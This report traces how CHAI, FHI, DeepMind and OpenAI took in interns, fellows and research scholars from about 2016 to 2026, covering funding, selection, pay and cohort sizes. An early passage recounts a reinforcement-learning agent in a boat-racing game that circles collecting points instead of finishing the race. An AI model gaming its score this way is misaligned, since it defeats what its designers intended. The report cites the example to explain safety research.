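# Internships and Scholar Programmes at Early AI Safety Research Centers: Berkeley, Oxford, DeepMind and OpenAI

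## Why research centers began taking in newcomers

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, including far more capable future ones, from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical work that uses mathematics, code and experiments, and the rest concerns strategy, policy and governance. In the late 2010s, a few research centers and AI laboratories began to take on interns, fellows and salaried trainees who had little or no record in the field. These organizations included the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco.

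Dario Amodei, a physicist who had moved into machine learning and worked on safety at OpenAI, described the technical work in an interview, *#3 – Dario Amodei on OpenAI* (Wiblin, 2017). One of his examples was an agent that learned a boat-racing game through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The game awarded points for passing targets along the course. This had seemed a sensible stand-in for winning, but the agent circled in a lagoon full of targets instead of finishing the race. Amodei separated failures like this one, where the objective is wrong, from failures where the objective is fine but something goes wrong in training, for instance because the system is later used in situations unlike its training data.

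Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had just tried a partial fix for wrong objectives. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one. From many such choices, a neural network learns to score behavior by what the person seems to want, and the agent trains against that score instead of a hand-written one. About half an hour of clicking was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

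Research methods varied across the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit near the Berkeley campus, relied more on mathematics and formal logic. Amodei, by contrast, told Wiblin he was "pretty suspicious" of work without empirical feedback. FHI researchers spent much of their time studying which present actions matter most for humanity's long-term future, work they called macrostrategy. Part of a newcomer's first job was to work out which of these areas to join.

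Very few people worked on AI safety for a living in the mid-2010s. According to the 2017 overview *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. At the end of 2016, MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain (another of Google's AI research groups) had between 0.5 and 1.5. That is about a dozen people across four organizations, but the count is rough because the company figures rest on anecdotal hiring information and the overview leaves out mainstream computer scientists whose work might have been relevant.

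Later counts don't make the field's early size much clearer. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, about 600 of them technical. It put the 2015 figure at about 50, but its model assumes every organization has had its present staff since the year it was founded. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered 30 people at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

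Spending grew faster, roughly doubling each year to about $6.6 million in 2016. Some of that growth was higher pay. In these estimates, a researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI could cost about ten times as much while doing similar work. Still, the 2017 overview contained a warning that slow hiring at the new academic centers would hold back spending. Amodei thought that plenty of people in AI cared about safety but that very strong machine learning talent was scarce. The centers probably started taking in people they would have to train mainly because there were too few people they could hire.

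An ordinary degree did not fill the gap. Amodei advised getting a PhD in machine learning, but that trained people as machine learning researchers, and they had to learn about safety elsewhere. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet. There were also few professors to supervise it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, wrote in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on these risks than Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The path into strategy and policy was even less established, and the 2017 overview included a suggestion that someone create a master's or PhD course in those subjects.

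Some people got in by other routes. Amodei's co-author Chris Olah never went to college, and several others did a year or two of a PhD, interned at a place like OpenAI or DeepMind, and then got hired.

### The four hosts

Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched CHAI in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. His co-investigators and collaborators came from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Much of the planned research concerned value alignment, using methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. Besides funding research, Open Philanthropy's staff hoped the center would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build a career on it. They estimated a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year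 and have a reasonably good reputation.

FHI was older and came to AI through work on other subjects. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and in its first years it had three other salaried researchers and a major focus on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its life, tells this history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). FHI had hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, before the book came out, but the large sums arrived afterwards, including £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) lists about 24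 people, including associates and support staff. By Sandberg's account, the headcount peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, a caution that applies more to his judgments than to his dates.

Google bought DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, in 2014 for £400 million, according to Business Insider. The same article reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's AI safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. Leike came from FHI and stayed on there as a research associate. In 2016, researchers from FHI and DeepMind met weekly and held monthly seminars, alternating between Oxford and London. DeepMind's safety researchers started a public blog in September 2018. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) introduced its first post, which sorted the technical problems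 into specification (giving a system the right goal), robustness (keeping it safe under unexpected conditions) and assurance (being able to monitor and control it).

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit at the end of 2015. When Wiblin visited in 2017, it had about 55 staff. The safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join within weeks. Amodei counted three or four people doing technical safety work of some sort, and said that some of CHAI's interns came to OpenAI.

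### The forms of entry

Interns usually spent a summer on one project, advised by a researcher who served as their mentor. In the first call from CHAI and MIRI, *CHCAI MIRI research internship in AI safety* (CHCAI was CHAI's early abbreviation), the expected stay was twelve weeks from early June. The hosts covered basic living expenses, but the call doesn't mention a salary or which of the two would be the formal employer. They called the program "new and somewhat experimental" and warned that supervisors would guide research but not teach the material. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute paid its interns and asked them to stay for at least two and a half months. Interns left with a piece of research, sometimes a publication, and a mentor who knew their work, but they received no qualification.

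The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) specialized in the salaried scholar post and may have invented it. It started its Research Scholars Programme partly because it found many job applicants too narrow in their interests. Scholars held an ordinary university contract. FHI's *Senior Research Scholar* job description lists a 24-month term in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* describes the programme as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship." Scholars left with up to two years of paid experience and whatever work they had produced, but no degree.

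FHI's Summer Research Fellowship of 2020 was much shorter, lasting about six weeks, from 13 July to 21 August, with a stipend towards living expenses. These terms come second-hand from Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020). Fellows were supposed to finish with a research article or something similar.

A newcomer on a doctoral scholarship is a university student whose studies someone else funds, not an employee. Under the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, FHI offered up to eight students starting in 2019–20 full funding for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, along with office space at FHI and a chance to take part in the RSP. A DPhil takes three or four years, and this was the only one of these routes that ended in a degree. Such funding was hard to get. In 2018, Open Philanthropy chose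 seven of more than 180 applicants for its separate fellowship for machine learning PhD students.

Company residencies paid people switching into AI from other fields and trained them on the job. Google Brain's lasted a year. Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman (2018) announced a six-month version, the OpenAI Fellows, in *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018*. Fellows spent two months working through a curriculum and writing a proposal, then four months on the project. They could hope for a job afterward, and OpenAI hired all six of the autumn 2018 class (OpenAI, 2019), although it had given priority from the start to applicants who could stay on. The program offered general training in AI research, on topics such as robotics and generative models, and OpenAI did not present it as a safety program. A newcomer who wanted to work on safety could use it to get the machine learning background that Amodei considered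 essential.

### A short timeline

- 2016: FHI hosts three research interns. On 7 November its call for more, in AI safety and reinforcement learning, goes up on the forum LessWrong, where crmflynn (2016) posts it as *FHI is accepting applications for internships in the area of AI Safety*.
- 11 February 2017: MIRI (2017) announces the joint summer internship with CHAI.
- 16 January 2018: DanielFilan (2018), in *Research internship position at CHAI*, advertises the next round at Berkeley.
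- 30 May 2018: OpenAI opens applications for its second class of Fellows.
- October 2018: the RSP begins, with help from the new money that the Oxford Martin School reported in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*.
- Autumn 2019: the first students on FHI's DPhil scholarships are due to start.
- 2020: Oxford's philosophy faculty freezes hiring and fundraising at FHI. FHI holds its Summer Research Fellowship remotely.
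- November 2020 and October 2023: CHAI calls for interns again, going by the posts collected in EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.
- 16 April 2024: FHI closes.
- 2026: the Berkeley internship is the likeliest of these routes to be open still. An undated page from CHAI lists seven mentors who will accept interns, and CHAI also has a policy internship. The Oxford programs ended with FHI. OpenAI's notices for Fellows and interns date from 2018 and 2019 and settle nothing about the present.

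### The surviving record

Most of the surviving evidence is job notices, participants' accounts, papers, and lists of where people went next, with far more for Oxford than for the two companies. Notices record only what a host intended. FHI planned for six to twelve summer fellows in 2020 and ended up with 27. Participants chose whether to write accounts, and those who left early or had a bad time may well not have done so. Papers don't show who was responsible for the work. FHI's list of work by its research scholars includes a COVID-19 study in *Science* with nineteen authors, but doesn't indicate which of them were scholars or what they contributed. Career lists favor successes. CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) named nine former interns but gave destinations for only two, a job at DeepMind and a PhD place at Stanford.

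## What the Berkeley internship offered, from its calls for applicants

CHAI and MIRI started the Berkeley internship together and advertised the first round on MIRI's blog on 11 February 2017, when CHAI was about six months old. They already shared a researcher, Andrew Critch, a MIRI research fellow who had just started a two-year stint at CHAI to help launch its research program, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI March 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

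### The joint call of 2017

Applicants had less than three weeks, until 1 March, to submit a form, a CV, a piece of technical writing of which they were the primary author, and a research proposal of one or two pages. The proposal had to outline a problem they could make progress on over a summer, suggest some promising ways to attack it, and be aimed at a particular research agenda or adviser. It didn't commit them to that project; the hosts wanted to see whether they could make concrete suggestions about an open problem. The operation was small. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) gave the personal email address of Beth Barnes for applications, and CHAI later listed her among its first interns.

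Six advisers offered topics. Daniel Filan of CHAI suggested corrigibility (designing systems that let people correct them or switch them off) and ways of inferring what people prefer. His colleague Dylan Hadfield-Menell hoped for people with a background in theoretical economics, who could study safety problems as games in which a machine tries to help a person whose preferences it has to learn. Critch's list included agents that can read each other's source code, and "negotiable" reinforcement learning, in which two parties with different beliefs build one machine to act for both. Critch had recently proved that an efficient policy for such a machine must, over time, give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. A policy is efficient in this sense if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party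 judging by its own beliefs. The three advisers from MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Scott Garrabrant and Patrick LaVictoire, pointed applicants to their institute's agendas. Much of this was theory, and an intern could have done a good part of it without a computing budget.

The hosts mostly expected applicants who had a PhD or were working on one, either in a field close to AI safety or in another field they were leaving to work on it. They were also open to exceptional undergraduates and master's students with publications or projects. Interns from outside the US would most likely need a J-1 visa, the American visa for exchange visitors, and the hosts promised to help with the paperwork. They also offered some help with finding housing but didn't guarantee it, and the call doesn't mention travel costs. Applicants were to hear back by 20 March, and the internship was to start in early June.

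### Later calls and cohorts, 2018 to 2021

By January 2018 CHAI was advertising under its own name. The 2017 adviser, posting on LessWrong as DanielFilan, linked to CHAI's jobs page without giving any terms. A moderator then took the post off the front page under a rule against organizational announcements, so it may not have reached many people who didn't already follow CHAI. The link with MIRI continued. An undated CHAI news item describes a second weekend workshop where research interns from both places discussed open problems.

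In January 2019, CHAI congratulated nine interns from its first two cohorts, 2017 and 2018. That would be four or five a year, or a few more if the list is incomplete. Each of the nine had spent "a semester" at the center. CHAI reported at the time that two of them, Matthew Rahtz and Aaron Tucker, went with four CHAI graduate students to the 2018 NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

No call for the 2019 intake seems to survive. For the 2020 intake, CHAI's assistant director posted a reminder, *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* (martinfukui, 2019), two days before the deadline, inviting undergraduates and graduate students interested in technical safety to apply. CHAI relied partly on word of mouth, so it also asked readers to tell others. The post did not state the internship's length, pay or visa terms.

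The pandemic made the 2020 program remote. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) is the most informative cohort notice because it gives each person's background, mentor and project. Of the eight interns, three were undergraduates, three were in or about to start a master's program, one was a PhD student, and one was a mathematics graduate who had worked in finance for a few years. So the typical intern was more junior than the hosts had expected in 2017.

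Their projects were narrow enough to fit a summer. Eric Michaud, a Berkeley undergraduate, worked on making learned reward models interpretable, to find out what a system trained to score behavior actually rewards. Stephen Casper of Harvard studied clustering and modularity in neural networks, or whether a network divides into distinct parts. Harry Giles, the former finance worker, studied the theoretical case for Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human choice in which people pick better options more often, but not always, and the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its value to them. Researchers need some model of this sort for a machine to infer preferences from behavior, since people make mistakes.

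In the next call, CHAI (2020) set two deadlines, 23 November for people who wanted an early answer and 13 December for everyone else. Applicants needed a background in mathematics and computer science. Research experience in machine learning, previously almost required, was now a strong advantage, and CHAI added professional software engineers to its examples of suitable applicants. CHAI again did not mention pay, the length of the internship or visas.

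That call led to what was then the largest cohort. CHAI welcomed sixteen people, all with remote mentors (CHAI, 2021). Thirteen were interns, and three were "collaborators" who worked with particular doctoral students. Ten of the interns came from universities outside the US, including Hong Kong, Melbourne, Amsterdam and Cambridge. Remote work probably helped, because interns who stayed at home did not need a J-1 visa, a room in Berkeley or a desk at CHAI.

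### How an internship ran

The fullest account of selection comes from *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13* (2023), a forum post that reproduces CHAI's announcement for 2024. Applicants sent a résumé, an academic transcript and either a research proposal, if they already had a project in mind, or a cover letter. Most interns had no project in mind when they applied. CHAI asked these applicants to explain in the letter why they wanted to work there rather than at another lab, what they hoped to achieve and which areas of AI interested them.

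The rest took about three months:

1. CHAI reviewed the applications for motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability, and aimed to reply by late November.
2. Those who got through took an online programming test and heard the result by late December.
3. From January, mentors who were interested in an applicant got in touch to arrange an interview. Some applicants talked to several mentors.
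4. In the first half of February, individual mentors made offers. Anyone with more than one offer could choose between them.

The third step mattered most, because a strong applicant who did well on the test could still get no interview if their interests matched no available mentor's. A good match with one doctoral student was enough for a place.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes the early stages of applying to CHAI's 2026 program. The form took yeedrag an hour and the test took two, and CHAI asked for no references. Candidates chose one of three programming problems. yeedrag got full marks on byte-pair encoding, a method for splitting text into the chunks that language models read, and advised others to avoid Monte Carlo tree search, which had a reputation for being very hard. By comparison, yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to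 MATS, a larger mentoring program in the field. CHAI mistakenly invited everyone to the second stage, sent rejections an hour later to those who hadn't got through, and then rejected them again after a week. In mid-December 2025, yeedrag was still waiting to hear about the next round.

Interns agreed on a start date with their mentor, typically in April or May, and stayed for 12 to 16 weeks. Under the 2023 terms they earned $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 a month remotely, so a full in-person internship paid roughly $14,000 to $18,000. CHAI accepted international applicants but didn't specify a visa in the announcement.

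Each intern had one main project. In its notice on the first cohorts, CHAI described doctoral students guiding interns from the beginning of a project "all the way to publication." CHAI was more careful in its 2020 call, writing that a project "may culminate in a workshop or conference paper." Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the big machine learning conferences. They usually accept shorter or less finished work, so they are a realistic target for someone with three or four months.

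Besides working on their project, interns took part in much of a doctoral student's weekly routine. They went to research seminars and social lunches, and they could attend CHAI's annual workshop, which in some years took place during a spring or summer internship. More than 150 people, including professors, industry researchers and policymakers, attended the June 2021 workshop online (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*). In June 2023 more than 200 attended in person at a conference center on the California coast. CHAI presented all this as a way to experience what a PhD would be like, which is useful for someone deciding whether to do one.

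By 2025 the interns were back in an office. Rachum (2025), in *Research update*, described three rows of workstations on a floor that CHAI shared with the rest of Berkeley's AI researchers, and 20 other interns working on their own research directions. Many had teamed up, but Rachum preferred to work alone, spent the first month on why cooperation among simulated agents rose and fell in cycles, and gave a talk about it at the weekly all-hands meeting. Including Rachum, there were 21 interns, more than the whole 2021 group with its collaborators.

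### Doctoral students as supervisors

CHAI could take this many newcomers mainly because its professors did not have to supervise them. By Russell's count, the center had nine faculty investigators and about 25 PhD students in April 2022. The faculty had their own doctoral students to advise, and Russell alone gave 29 invited talks in the 18 months the report covers. Doctoral students have more time for weekly meetings and are usually doing the technical work themselves.

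Doctoral students also have projects that need more people. By 2023, CHAI usually matched interns with mentors who already had a project idea. This saves beginners weeks of looking for a problem of the right size and gives mentors a reason to see the work finished. Michaud's project, for example, became a NeurIPS workshop paper that same year, written with Russell and Adam Gleave, the doctoral student who had advised it. But interns lose some independence under this arrangement, since they might never have to propose a problem of their own, as the 2017 applicants did.

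The arrangement also limits the number of interns. The eight interns of 2020 had eight mentors. Gleave and Michael Dennis took two interns each, and two of the interns had a pair of mentors. At that ratio, a center with 25 doctoral students, not all of whom want an intern in a given year, can't offer many more than 20 or 30 places. Supervisors also leave when they finish their PhDs, as Gleave and Dennis both did in the year to April 2023. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted four completed PhDs that year and only two new graduate students.

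CHAI seems to have coped partly by adding mentors. It hired three postdoctoral researchers that same year, and the 2023 call offered mentoring by "a CHAI PhD student or postdoc." CHAI's recent list of mentor profiles also includes Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist who studies how recommender systems affect people and society. CHAI introduces the list as one of seven mentors, but it contains ten profiles. Ten mentors with two interns each, or seven with three, would be about enough for a group as large as the 2025 one, although the list is undated and may belong to another year. Putting interns in teams also helps, since a mentor can meet two interns on the same project in a single hour.

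Money could limit the number of interns as much as the supply of mentors. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a grant of $500,000 over two years, made after February 2022, for interns' stipends, software and computing. The grant went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that collaborates with CHAI. At the 2023 rates, $250,000 a year would pay for 14 to 18 interns in Berkeley if none of it were spent on software or computing. A group of 21 would have needed other funds or a good number of remote interns.

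### From the first call to the latest

The latest call was for 2026 and closed on 5 October 2025. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a listing on effectivealtruism.org, gives the same length and pay as in 2023. In-person attendance was preferred but not required, and most projects were supposed to lead to workshop papers with the intern as first author, normally the person who did most of the work. According to a note on the page, AI generated the text, so the claim about papers may not be in CHAI's own words.

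| Intake | Applications closed | Length | Pay | International applicants | Known size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1 March 2017 | About 12 weeks | Basic living expenses | J-1 visa, with help | At least 9 with 2018 |
| 2018 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | See 2017 |
| 2020 | 15 December 2019 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 8, remote |
| 2021 | 13 December 2020 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 13, plus 3 collaborators, remote |
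| 2024 | 13 November 2023 | 12–16 weeks | $5,000 a month, or $3,500 remote | Accepted | Unknown |
| 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 21 |
| 2026 | 5 October 2025 | 12–16 weeks | $5,000 a month, or $3,500 remote | Accepted | Unknown |

CHAI's notices for 2018, 2020 and 2021 were short and linked to a fuller posting, which may well have given applicants the terms missing here.

Pay is the clearest improvement since 2017, although the monthly rate did not rise between 2023 and 2025. Selection changed more than pay did. The first applicants had to show that they could already write and think like researchers, which favored people well into a PhD. Later applicants could get in with good grades, programming skill and a convincing letter, provided a mentor liked them. They also had to apply earlier, with the deadline five or six months before the expected start in the round that opened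 in 2023, compared with about three months in 2017.

The internship's research topics changed with the field. The 2023 post mentions interpretability and the robustness of large language models, and its writer warned that readers might not guess this from CHAI's website. Among the recent mentors, Ben Plaut wants to train systems to notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation and then act cautiously, for instance by asking for help. Others work on probabilistic inference or machine learning for healthcare, topics very different from MIRI's 2017 agendas.

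In April 2024 CHAI also advertised a policy internship for enrolled students who wanted to turn policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy. It had the same length and pay as the technical internship, and interns were also expected to finish with a first-author paper. However, they had to come to Berkeley, and the announced selection process did not include a programming test.

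CHAI does not appear to have published a call for 2027 interns by early December 2026, whereas applications for 2026 had closed in early October 2025. An undated copy of CHAI's *Work With Us* page lists a postdoctoral fellowship and a form for would-be collaborators, but no internship. CHAI may be running late, since applications for 2020 and 2021 stayed open until mid-December.

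## What Oxford offered, from its job descriptions and programme pages

FHI's main program for newcomers, the Research Scholars Programme (RSP), paid people for two years to find out what they should work on, whereas a Berkeley intern usually joined a project that a doctoral student had already thought of. According to Sandberg, FHI started RSP because too many applicants for its ordinary jobs had narrow interests and cared little about linking their research to anyone else's.

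Owen Cotton-Barratt, who directed the program, put more of the blame on academic careers. In Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021), he pointed out that very few FHI researchers had taken a straight academic path to their subject. He himself had moved from a PhD in mathematics to moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which ethical view is right. He argued that universities steer young researchers into fields that already have grants, supervisors and colleagues who can recognize good work. It is hard to build a career on a question that nobody studies yet, because it has none of these. This fits Sandberg's version well enough, since an institute that recruits from specialized departments will mostly hear from specialists. But both men worked at FHI, and neither gave figures on who had been applying.

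The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wanted scholars to let macrostrategy guide their choice of projects, but the projects could be almost anything. It suggested advising governments, developing software, running workshops or setting up new institutions, and it welcomed people who planned to go into policy or grant-making. Everyone had to do some research, but that could mean trying to resolve a confusion or writing a good summary of an area that lacked one.

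Open Philanthropy provided much of the money. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes how FHI was to use a large 2018 award over three years. The largest parts of the award included an "education and training program" under Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity and AI governance, and some of the money depended on whether FHI could hire people. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* describes two more grants from May 2020, totalling £1,298,023, for hiring future scholars. FHI planned to take about eight people in its next round. If the grants were for that round alone, they provided roughly £81,000 per scholar per year, more than twice the top salary FHI had advertised for the senior grade. The difference could have gone on pensions, university overheads, program staff or later scholars.

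### An ordinary university contract

The Future of Humanity Institute's job description for senior scholars in the Faculty of Philosophy is undated, but it almost certainly comes from early 2019, because FHI expected to notify applicants on "Friday 22nd February," and that date fell on a Friday that year. The post was full-time and paid £32,236 to £36,609 a year. It was fixed at 24 months, with an extension possible if there was money for it. No salary range seems to survive for the junior grade, but FHI said it paid people according to experience.

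Sandberg writes that firing people was basically impossible inside the university, so FHI liked contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on someone who might not work out. He guesses that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. That figure covers the whole staff, and the share among research scholars may have been quite different.

In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) took separate applications for the two grades, although it said the jobs were much alike in practice. The junior grade was for people without much research experience. They typically had an undergraduate degree, finished or not, in a technical subject such as mathematics, computer science, biology, economics or analytic philosophy. People with a master's degree or partway through a doctorate could also apply at this level. Senior scholars had a PhD, or a master's degree and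 further research experience. Anyone unsure which grade to choose could apply for both. FHI didn't require a first-class degree, and it would consider historians and social scientists.

The job description presented the senior post as a conventional research job. The Future of Humanity Institute expected the holder to publish, speak at conferences and, if necessary, develop ideas for bringing in research income. The duties also specified a subject, "existential risk and artificial intelligence strategy," which is much narrower than the range FHI described to applicants elsewhere. Some of the wording probably came from the university's standard forms, since the same document let scholars decide which activities would most help their own development.

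Foreign applicants were eligible, and FHI could apply for their visas. The university also offered loans for the visa costs of staff and their dependents. But scholars were legally required to live in the UK for the whole contract, and in normal times FHI expected them in the office about three days a week. It would sometimes agree to part-time work, but never to fully remote work. The RSP therefore required a much bigger move than an internship at CHAI, where interns could come for a summer or, in some years, work from home.

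### Getting in

Applicants in 2020 sent a CV, a covering letter that addressed the selection criteria, the names of two referees and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The Future of Humanity Institute wanted the following in the statement:

- About 250 words listing concrete questions the applicant was curious about, ideally ones with definite answers that they could imagine finding within months or years.
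- About 250 words listing ideas for projects, in research or otherwise, that might be valuable for the world.
- About 350 words on each of two projects the applicant could pursue: why it would be valuable, how they would go about it, and what worried them most about the idea.

In 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) asked senior applicants for three project ideas in up to 1,200 words, with no list of questions. It later asked for two ideas, which could be rough and which nobody had to pursue after joining. FHI preferred breadth and advised people to make their two projects different, whereas CHAI had wanted its first applicants to aim at a particular research agenda or adviser. FHI had apparently come to care more about what applicants were curious about.

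The Future of Humanity Institute closed applications at noon on 14 September 2020. It hoped to notify longlisted applicants that week, get their trial tasks back by 28 September, and interview between 6 and 8 October. That left only a few days to read what could easily have been 250 or more applications. FHI didn't describe the trial task in advance, but in 2019 it was a short piece of analysis that took two to four hours. FHI also took up references at the trial task stage, before deciding whom to interview.

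FHI was looking for people who read papers in several disciplines for fun, who habitually thought in numbers and about long-term outcomes, and who would fix problems without waiting to be asked. The program's project manager wrote in the comments under *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, a forum post from August 2020, that otherwise good applicants had failed because they described the value of their ideas too narrowly, leaving out the long term, or because they sounded overconfident and skipped over what might go wrong.

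The project manager also reported that nine people started from about 150 applications in the first round (6%), and ten from about 250 in the second (4%). A few others declined offers, so the chance of getting one was slightly higher. The 2020 Summer Research Fellowship was easier to get into, with 27 places for about 300 applicants.

FHI belonged to a small community in which many people knew each other through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. A reader of *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* asked, in effect, how many places went to people the selectors already knew. The director answered from memory that just under half of the scholars were unknown to everyone on the selection committee before they applied. About half of the others had spoken with him once. If he meant both cohorts, about nine scholars were strangers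 to the committee, five had had that single conversation, and five had had closer contact.

A scholar from the first cohort added that they knew none of the other eight scholars even moderately well, despite having worked for an effective altruism organization in Berlin since 2016 and attended several of the movement's conferences. The scholar had briefly met two of them at events, recognized the names of two more, and had never heard of the other four. This was a pleasant surprise to the scholar, who had thought of effective altruism as too insular. The evidence is limited, because people unknown to a colleague from Berlin could still be well known in Oxford. Neither answer shows whether knowing a selector helped, which would require figures on the several hundred people FHI turned down, some of whom presumably had connections too.

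### Two cohorts or three

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2020 call advertised around eight places in "a second cohort," likely to start in spring 2021. "Second" was almost certainly a mistake, perhaps left over from the earlier round. The project manager, writing about the same call, described it as the third and counted 19 scholars up to then, which matches the nine in the first round plus the ten in the second. The date in the senior job description, a Friday in February, fits the second round. Times Higher Education also wrote of a third cohort in March 2021.

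The project manager and the Berlin scholar both said the first cohort had nine scholars, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists ten people leaving in autumn 2020. FHI called them the first scholars to graduate but didn't say that all ten had started together. Scholars could leave early for another opportunity, so the tenth was probably from the second cohort.

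| Cohort | Applications closed | Start | Applications | Entrants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | July 2018 | October 2018 | About 150 | 9 |
| Second | By February 2019 | Probably 2019 | About 250 | 10 |
| Third | 14 September 2020 | April 2021, as planned | Unknown | About 8 planned |

It is harder to establish who came in through the 2020 call. The faculty had frozen hiring at FHI in 2020, but Times Higher Education reported on 24 March 2021 that the third cohort would start the next month. Plans that close to their date usually go ahead, so the cohort very probably existed. No list of its members seems to survive, and its exact size is uncertain, but there are three plausible candidates. CJLPA's *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, a pair of profiles on a journal's website, describes both men as research scholars at FHI, and MATS's *Michael Aird* describes Aird as a former one.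 None of the three is among the eight leavers whom FHI named in 2020, but neither source gives a start date, so any of them could have joined in 2019.

FHI expected to open applications again in 2021 but warned that the pandemic made the timing uncertain. No call for a fourth cohort seems to survive, although Good Ventures reports a further $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy for FHI's early-career programs.

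### How the two years ran

Scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. Four times a year they could pick a small research project and work on it for six weeks under a supervisor. The Future of Humanity Institute made these "project cycles" optional, and even someone who did all four would have had 28 weeks of the year left. In the second year, scholars chose a major project lasting three to six months, which emphasized producing something of tangible use.

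Each scholar had a personal adviser, who met them every two weeks to discuss plans, give feedback and offer support. Every quarter, scholars also reviewed their work with an advisory board they had chosen. A board like this can give frank advice, but scholars who wanted an easy time could presumably choose lenient reviewers. FHI didn't say what would happen if a scholar had a bad quarter.

The regular events were a weekly check-in and a seminar every two weeks where scholars presented unfinished work. FHI also paid for research visits and ran occasional retreats. It expected scholars to need less structure as they went on, and was willing to let them spend long periods with collaborators elsewhere. Scholars organized many of the reading groups and workshops themselves.

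FHI thought scholars would benefit more from the surroundings than from any of the formal arrangements. It shared its office and daily lunches with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation, which all worked on related questions. Scholars could meet researchers and grant-makers' advisers there without arranging anything. But the pandemic closed the office, and FHI told later applicants in its description that the lunches would be available only once the building reopened. Anyone who joined in spring 2021 may have missed much of what FHI considered most valuable.

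The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said that people with a clear idea of their long-term work, especially outside FHI's research areas, would often do better to start on it immediately among experts, for instance through a PhD. It also said the program was a bad fit for anyone with no interest in doing any research. Scholars didn't get detailed management, and some found the freedom hard. FHI told applicants to turn the program down if they had a better opportunity.

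This advice makes sense given why FHI set up the RSP. The programme was useful for a mathematician who suspected that another subject mattered more and wanted time to check, but much less useful for someone who had settled on a machine learning problem and needed close technical supervision.

### How much of it was about AI

AI was probably the largest subject, but a scholar could easily spend two years on something else. The Future of Humanity Institute listed 15 pieces of research that scholars had co-written. Going by the titles, eight are about AI, including one on the combined risks of AI and biotechnology. A ninth, the working paper "Shared Safety Module," probably is too. Four are about pandemics, pathogens or bioweapons. The last two deal with moral uncertainty and with defenses against human extinction in general.

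Technical AI safety was an even smaller part, with three of the 15, or four counting the working paper. The other AI pieces are about policy, forecasting and the overlap with biology. Two of the eight teaching programs that scholars ran or helped run were also about AI: a summer school on human-aligned AI and a seminar series on AI ethics.

These proportions are rough, because FHI picked the items partly to show different kinds of success and warned that much of the scholars' work wasn't public. Some of that work may well have been on AI strategy, where researchers sometimes prefer not to publish. Still, counting all 19 scholars of the first two cohorts as newcomers to AI safety would exaggerate what the program did for the field.

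### The AI safety internship

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offered a paid internship that was a shorter and more direct way in for people who already wanted to do technical safety work. In its 2018 call, FHI asked applicants to be free to come to Oxford for about 12 weeks to work on a specific project. It took applications on a rolling basis for internships starting in or after September 2018.

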